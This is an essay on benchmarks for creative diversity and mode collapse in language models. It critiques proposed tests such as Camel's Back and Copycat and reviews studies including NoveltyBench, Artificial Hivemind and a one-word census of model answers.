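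*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to score the game. Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models from 20 different starting texts, then fitted a line predicting a property of the last text from the same property of the first. If the slope is 0.2, for example, texts that start 10 points apart end about 2 points apart, so the chain has removed 80% of the difference. The slope shows whether different starting texts converge, without requiring exact matches. The chains removed the most difference when the models had to continue a text and the least when they had to rephrase it. The study measured only toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but a tester could apply the same method to embeddings.

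They also compared base and tuned versions of two models. Tuning seemed to strengthen the pull for toxicity and weaken it for reading difficulty, so more tuning does not always mean faster convergence. Gwern's score can also penalise accuracy. A model that summarises its story faithfully gets back roughly the summary it started with and may soon repeat itself, while a model that loses and invents details in every round can continue indefinitely without repeating itself.

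Camel's Back guards against this kind of drift. The model repeatedly edits a text, following instructions drawn at random from a long list, such as making it rhyme or translating it into Japanese. After each edit, a judge model checks whether the text is still acceptable and whether the edit followed the instruction. The test ends when a check fails or the text stops changing, so a model can't prolong it by producing rubbish. The tester can make the test harder by asking for several edits at once.

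### Blending and imitating styles

In the This & That test, the model reads two stories and writes one like both. The tester adds up the distances from the new story to the two originals, and the lowest total wins. A model that imposes its own style should produce a story far from both. Random text should also score badly, which is an advantage over tests that reward distance.

The essay doesn't specify which distance to use, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, two stories might have embeddings of length 1 at 90 degrees to each other. A perfect blend would lie halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each.

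| Output | Total cosine distance | Total Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect blend | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| Copy of one story | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The blend has the lower total under cosine distance, but the copy does under Euclidean distance. Whatever the angle between the originals, no story can have a lower Euclidean total than a copy of one of them, because a detour is never shorter than a straight line. The tester could use cosine distance or score each story by the larger of its two Euclidean distances, which would be 0.77 for the blend and 1.41 for the copy.

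Star Chameleon tests how well models imitate each other's writing. Each model writes some texts, and then every model writes a new second half for each text. The models then act as judges and try to tell the original second half from the imitations. Judges should often mistake a flexible model's imitations for the original, but recognize those of a model that falls back into its usual style.

The flaw in Star Chameleon is that competitors may all pass if they have collapsed in the same way, because models with the same style can easily imitate each other. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models, and found that different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did.

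Copycat avoids this problem by using openings from notable human authors, chosen to be as different as possible. The models complete the stories and a judge model ranks them by quality. Gwern admits that the judge may overlook severe distortions of the original story, or even reward them as morally superior. He suggests instead that judges match each ending to its opening. If a model steers a hundred stories towards the same kind of ending, the judges will do little better than chance, which is one in a hundred. This doesn't require the judge to have good taste, so it seems much safer than ranking by quality. The tester would have to remove characters' names, though, since they would reveal the correct match.

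### Being different on purpose

In Odd One Out, each model is given a list of ideas and asked for something as different from them as possible. A judge model or embedding distances then determine the ranking. The test should expose a model that stays close to the examples it is given, a common frustration in brainstorming. But a random string of characters may be further from ten detective novel plots than any eleventh plot is, so the test badly needs a check on relevance or quality, and the essay doesn't include one for this test.

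The Shaggy Dog Storytelling Contest tests for the habit of ending every story with a tidy lesson. Models try to write stories with no point, and other models try to state the moral or punchline. A storyteller scores lower the more these explanations agree, because agreement suggests that the story had a point.

Nonsense has an advantage in this contest too, because judges are likely to read different things into it. A very good shaggy dog story, on the other hand, could get the worst possible score if every judge correctly answers that it has no moral. The tester could count that answer as a success, but it would be harder to correct for judges who all tend to find the same stock moral in everything.

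### Working within limits

Quilting gives the model a shuffled set of fragments, such as short quotations or ideas. The model picks some, lists them and writes a story from them. The score combines the number of different selections the model makes over many attempts with the diversity of the stories. With ten fragments and three picks there are 120 possible selections, and a collapsed model should keep making the same few. The shuffling creates a loophole, because a model that always takes the first three fragments will get a different selection almost every time without making any real choice. The tester could check whether the picks depend on position.

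The Fermi Problem Contest has the clearest protection against noise. A Fermi problem asks for a rough estimate of something that seems impossible to know, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. There are usually many ways to make the estimate, such as starting from the number of households with pianos or the income a tuner needs. The model answers each question many times, the tester discards answers that are wrong by more than a factor of 100, and the score is the "total volume" of the rest. If one approach is too obvious, the prompt can give it as an example and ask for another.

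The filter checks only the final number, so a model could attach absurd reasoning to a roughly correct number of piano tuners and still get credit for variety. "Volume" also needs a definition, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and a hundred points in a thousand-dimensional space enclose zero volume. Average distance or effective modes would be a practical substitute.

### Several models writing together

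In Exquisite Corpse, models take turns adding to a story, and a judge rates the finished story. This tests whether a model gives its partners something to build on, which a score for its own part would not measure. Gwern proposes dividing the credit among the models by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much a player adds to the group's score over all the orders in which the players could join.

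For example, suppose stories score 4 when model A writes alone, 6 when model B writes alone, and 9 when they write together. A adds 4 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. B adds 6 or 5, so its value is 5.5. The two values add up to the joint score of 9. Six models can join in 720 different orders, so a tester would probably have to sample them.

The results depend on how the judge rates quality. A judge that favours tidy endings will reward models that write them. Gwern expects tests with several models to be more robust, and increasingly so with more diverse models, but models from different companies may not be diverse enough. When Wang and colleagues alternated between four models during paraphrasing, the two-step cycle persisted. They also found that a Llama model predicted other models' paraphrases increasingly well in later rounds, which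 suggests that the models were drifting towards similar wording. Similar wording doesn't prove that the models would agree in their judgements of fiction.

The essay's remaining tests mostly vary these methods.

| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same But Different | Writes a story, then more stories unlike one-line summaries of the earlier ones; similar to the benchmark AidanBench | Number of stories before it gives up or quality fails |
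| Don't Repeat Yourself | Completes prompts that contain a random number, object, name or concept | Volume of the embeddings |
| Extreme Style Transfer | Summarises a story, then rewrites it in another genre from the summary alone | Difference from the original |
| This & That—But Not Like That | Writes a story like one example and unlike another | Distance from the bad example minus distance from the good one |
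| Subversion | Writes the opposite of its own story | Whether a judge agrees that the two are opposites |
| Rubric Writing | Follows a list of features such as tone, place and form, which the tester changes one at a time | How much the text changes |
| Thematic Apperception Test | Writes stories about a detailed picture or a description of one | None given |
| Charades | Does the same with descriptions of sounds, smells, tastes or textures | None given |
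| Tasting Test Notes | Describes one sense in terms of another, such as a picture as a sound | None given |
| Worldbuilding | Invents a story prompt and a detailed setting | Diversity of the results |
| Fanfic Fantasizing | Writes a story, then lists what it left unsaid | Length of the list |
| Copycat: Truesight | Completes a human author's opening | How rarely judges can identify the model |
| Style Laboratory | Invents and describes a new style, which all the models then use | Average change in the models' stories |

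Fanfic Fantasizing is the easiest test to exploit because a model can pad its list with trivial items. Style Laboratory is more demanding because a description must also change how other models write. But an instruction to write gibberish would change their stories enormously, so Style Laboratory also needs a quality check.

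## What have diversity benchmarks found since?

In 2024 Gwern could not think of any benchmark that stressed diversity and punished mode collapse, although *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* notes that one of its tests, Same But Different, appears to resemble AidanBench. *AidanBench*, by McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues, gives a model open-ended questions, such as why Rome fell or how to solve Los Angeles's traffic problem. After each answer, the program shows the model all its earlier answers and asks for a new one. It moves on to the next question when an LLM judge finds an answer incoherent, or when the answer's embedding is too close to that of an earlier answer. One version of the code uses limits of 3 out of 10 for coherence and 0.1 for cosine distance, while SourcePulse's *AidanBench* page lists 15 out of 100 and 0.15.

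In an early set of results, Mistral Large 2 came first, 25% ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o scored lower than the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The scores barely correlated (0.19) with the popularity ranking that Gwern blames for pulling models towards the lowest common denominator. That fits his complaint that popularity rankings miss diversity, though a noisy test would also correlate weakly with any other measure.

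In January 2025 andrewimpellitteri began coding the tests proposed in the essay. The resulting benchmark, creativity_bench, covers five of them: Free Association, the Telephone Game, Camel's Back, Don't Repeat Yourself and Extreme Style Transfer. The developer lacked the computing power to run it on more than a few small models, so it produced no results for the large closed models that Gwern cares about most.

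### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (2025), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a much larger test, with 1,100 prompts. The researchers chose 100 by hand, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran each prompt ten times on each of twenty models, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1.

The main score is the number of different answers among the ten. Two answers count as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. On another 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with people 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to its appendix. Its mistakes should push scores towards the middle,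 because it will sometimes count a collapsed model's repetitions as different answers and a varied model's different answers as the same. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one model is more varied than another.

A second score, called utility, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, the user's "patience". NoveltyBench sets p at 0.8. A reward model rates each answer's quality u from 1 to 10, and any answer that repeats an earlier one counts as zero:

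utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × (u₁ + p·u₂ + p²·u₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·uₖ)

Suppose a model gives three answers with qualities 8, 8 and 6. If all three differ, the sum is 8 + 6.4 + 3.84 = 18.24, and multiplying by 0.41 gives a utility of 7.5. If the second answer repeats the first, the 6.4 disappears and the utility falls to 4.9. With ten answers, a model that gave the same perfect answer every time would score only 2.2.

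These are some of the results, averaged over the prompts, with the highest utility first:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the most variety but low utility because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the twenty models. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family, but GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one. The table dates from early 2025, and all these models are now old.

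Claude's low scores on NoveltyBench may not contradict the essay's report that users often like Claude 3 best and that some Suno users turn to it for lyrics. NoveltyBench measures how much a model's answers vary when the request stays the same. A lyricist may care more about whether the model can follow an unusual request, and a model with a narrow default could still do that. The same model can score very differently on such properties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second on AidanBench, where a model can see its earlier answers and has to avoid them, but last on NoveltyBench, where it can't see them, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. Neither benchmark measures flexibility of style, which several of Gwern's tests are meant to capture.

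NoveltyBench also compared three models with eight people, all members of the research team, on the hand-picked prompts. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o gave answers including Silvermist, Luna Mist and Luna Cascade, while the people's answers included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg. Paraphrasing the prompts or adding a standing instruction to give unique answers increased the models' variety only slightly. But when the researchers left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the people's variety. The eight people worked or studied at the same institution, so a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers.

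NoveltyBench leaves open how much variety users want. GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023 in all five sample answers. The eight people named eight different cars, but each would probably have repeated their own choice if asked again. This repetition is a fault only if a model should answer like a group of people rather than like one person.

### Do different models give the same answers?

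Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that users may not get much more variety by switching between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and had more than 70 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

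These figures look less alarming beside a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline. Random pairs usually answer different requests, so they share no topic or format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest of the averages between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. The repetition is real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering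 the same question.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues counted the comparisons in answers that the first group had collected from 43 models, and found the river in 90% and weaving in 3%. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the figures were 80% and 14%. The second cluster largely disappears in the 43-model data, but the river's 90% share is hardly evidence of variety. However, time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

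Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to increase the variety by changing the prompt. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the estimated number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the new variety may therefore be in the wording, which would fit NoveltyBench's finding that asking for unique answers achieves little.

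### Judges and disagreement

*Artificial Hivemind* is also relevant to the essay's complaint about averaging people's tastes. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. They checked how well the average human ratings matched scores from reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models. The match was clearly weaker for answers of similar quality and for answers people disagreed about.

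Part of this decline is inevitable. When answers are about equally good, even an excellent judge's scores will correlate less with people's, because there is little difference in quality to detect. When people disagree, their average rating is also less precise. The decline is still a practical problem, because training a language model with a reward model that scores two equally popular answers differently will make it favour one of them. NoveltyBench's utility score has the same weakness, since its quality ratings come from a reward model. The 25 ratings per answer show how much people disagree, but they don't by themselves separate lasting differences in taste from noise, which is what Gwern asked the two developers about.

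### Models compared with people

*Artificial Hivemind* gives no human baseline for any of its similarity figures. People might also choose the river very often, since it is an ancient metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online pilot, but they did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers. Gwern's warning about raters who cheat with AI also applies to human baselines.

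Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared models with people on three standard creativity tests. The Alternate Uses Task asks for creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of words, each prompted by the one before, and the Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, reports results for 102 people and seven models from seven developers. The table gives the average cosine distance between the responses of two people or two models.

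| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The gaps were very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. But the models' individual answers were about as original as the people's, so a test that scored each response on its own would have missed the difference.

Some of the gap on Alternate Uses came from the form of the answers. When the researchers counted only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between their full responses from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the people's 0.738.

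One-word answers avoid the problem of form. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 simple prompts, eight times each, and counted exact matches, with no embeddings or LLM judge. The models answered "Name a tree" with "oak" 95% of the time. When asked for any word, they gave "serendipity" 46% of the time.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with an earlier survey of American students. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. The most common answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. When asked for a tree, only 31% of the students named an oak. In one of the two exceptions, two thirds of the students named the United States when asked for a country. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only their first.

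Asking for something unusual mostly replaced one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

The census also shows that a model can be repetitive without being conventional. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times, while the usual answer was cheddar. NoveltyBench would count this as complete collapse, but a user tired of other chatbots might find Fable refreshing. Unconventional answers may also help explain the affection for Claude 3, since Claude 3 Haiku's answers differed more from other models' answers than most later Claude models' did.

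### Are models becoming more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 69 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The tasks were Alternate Uses, with ten objects, and the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave usable data from 68 models on one task and 67 on the other. Patel and colleagues divided the models into nine successive release periods and measured the average cosine distance between models from different providers within each period.

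On Alternate Uses, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that providers with many models weren't driving the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The trend was downward every time on both tasks.

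The decline is therefore robust to the choice of models, but its size is harder to interpret. The larger decline is on a task where the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single vector. If newer models format their lists more similarly, or write longer ones, the distance between embeddings could fall without any change in the ideas. The one-word comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same* shows how much the form of a response can affect results on this task. The earliest periods also contain few models, so each one strongly affects the slope.

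Parikh found no clear trend across developers. Among 58 models from six major providers, newer releases gave more conventional answers, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance when Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models also did until Opus 4.5, which gave the most conventional answers of all 105 models. Some later Claude models, including Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, became less conventional, while others, such as Opus 5.5, stayed close to the consensus.

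Some of the change may come from how developers serve their models. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn off reasoning, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their normal settings than with reasoning off. Chatbots could therefore have grown more alike just because reasoning became a common default. The evidence that today's models resemble each other more than people do is much stronger than the evidence that the resemblance is still growing.

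### Have developers responded?

Gwern hoped that public benchmarks would make developers care about diversity. Several now exist, but they measure what models write, so they can't show what developers were aiming for. Parikh thinks that the degree of collapse depends on training choices and that developers apparently don't optimise for any measure that tracks it. This is an inference from the models' answers, which provide mixed evidence. GPT and Gemini have moved steadily towards the consensus, which fits Parikh's view well. The recent Claude models that moved the other way might reflect a deliberate effort or a side effect of some other change.

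Developers can change these scores substantially. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V3-0324 descend from the same base model, but V3.2's answers were far less conventional, which Parikh attributes to its later training. Much of the difference disappeared at a temperature of 0, which suggests that this training mainly widened the range of answers the model samples from and changed its most likely answers less. Developers could make their intent clear by publishing diversity scores with each release and saying whether they trained the model to improve them.
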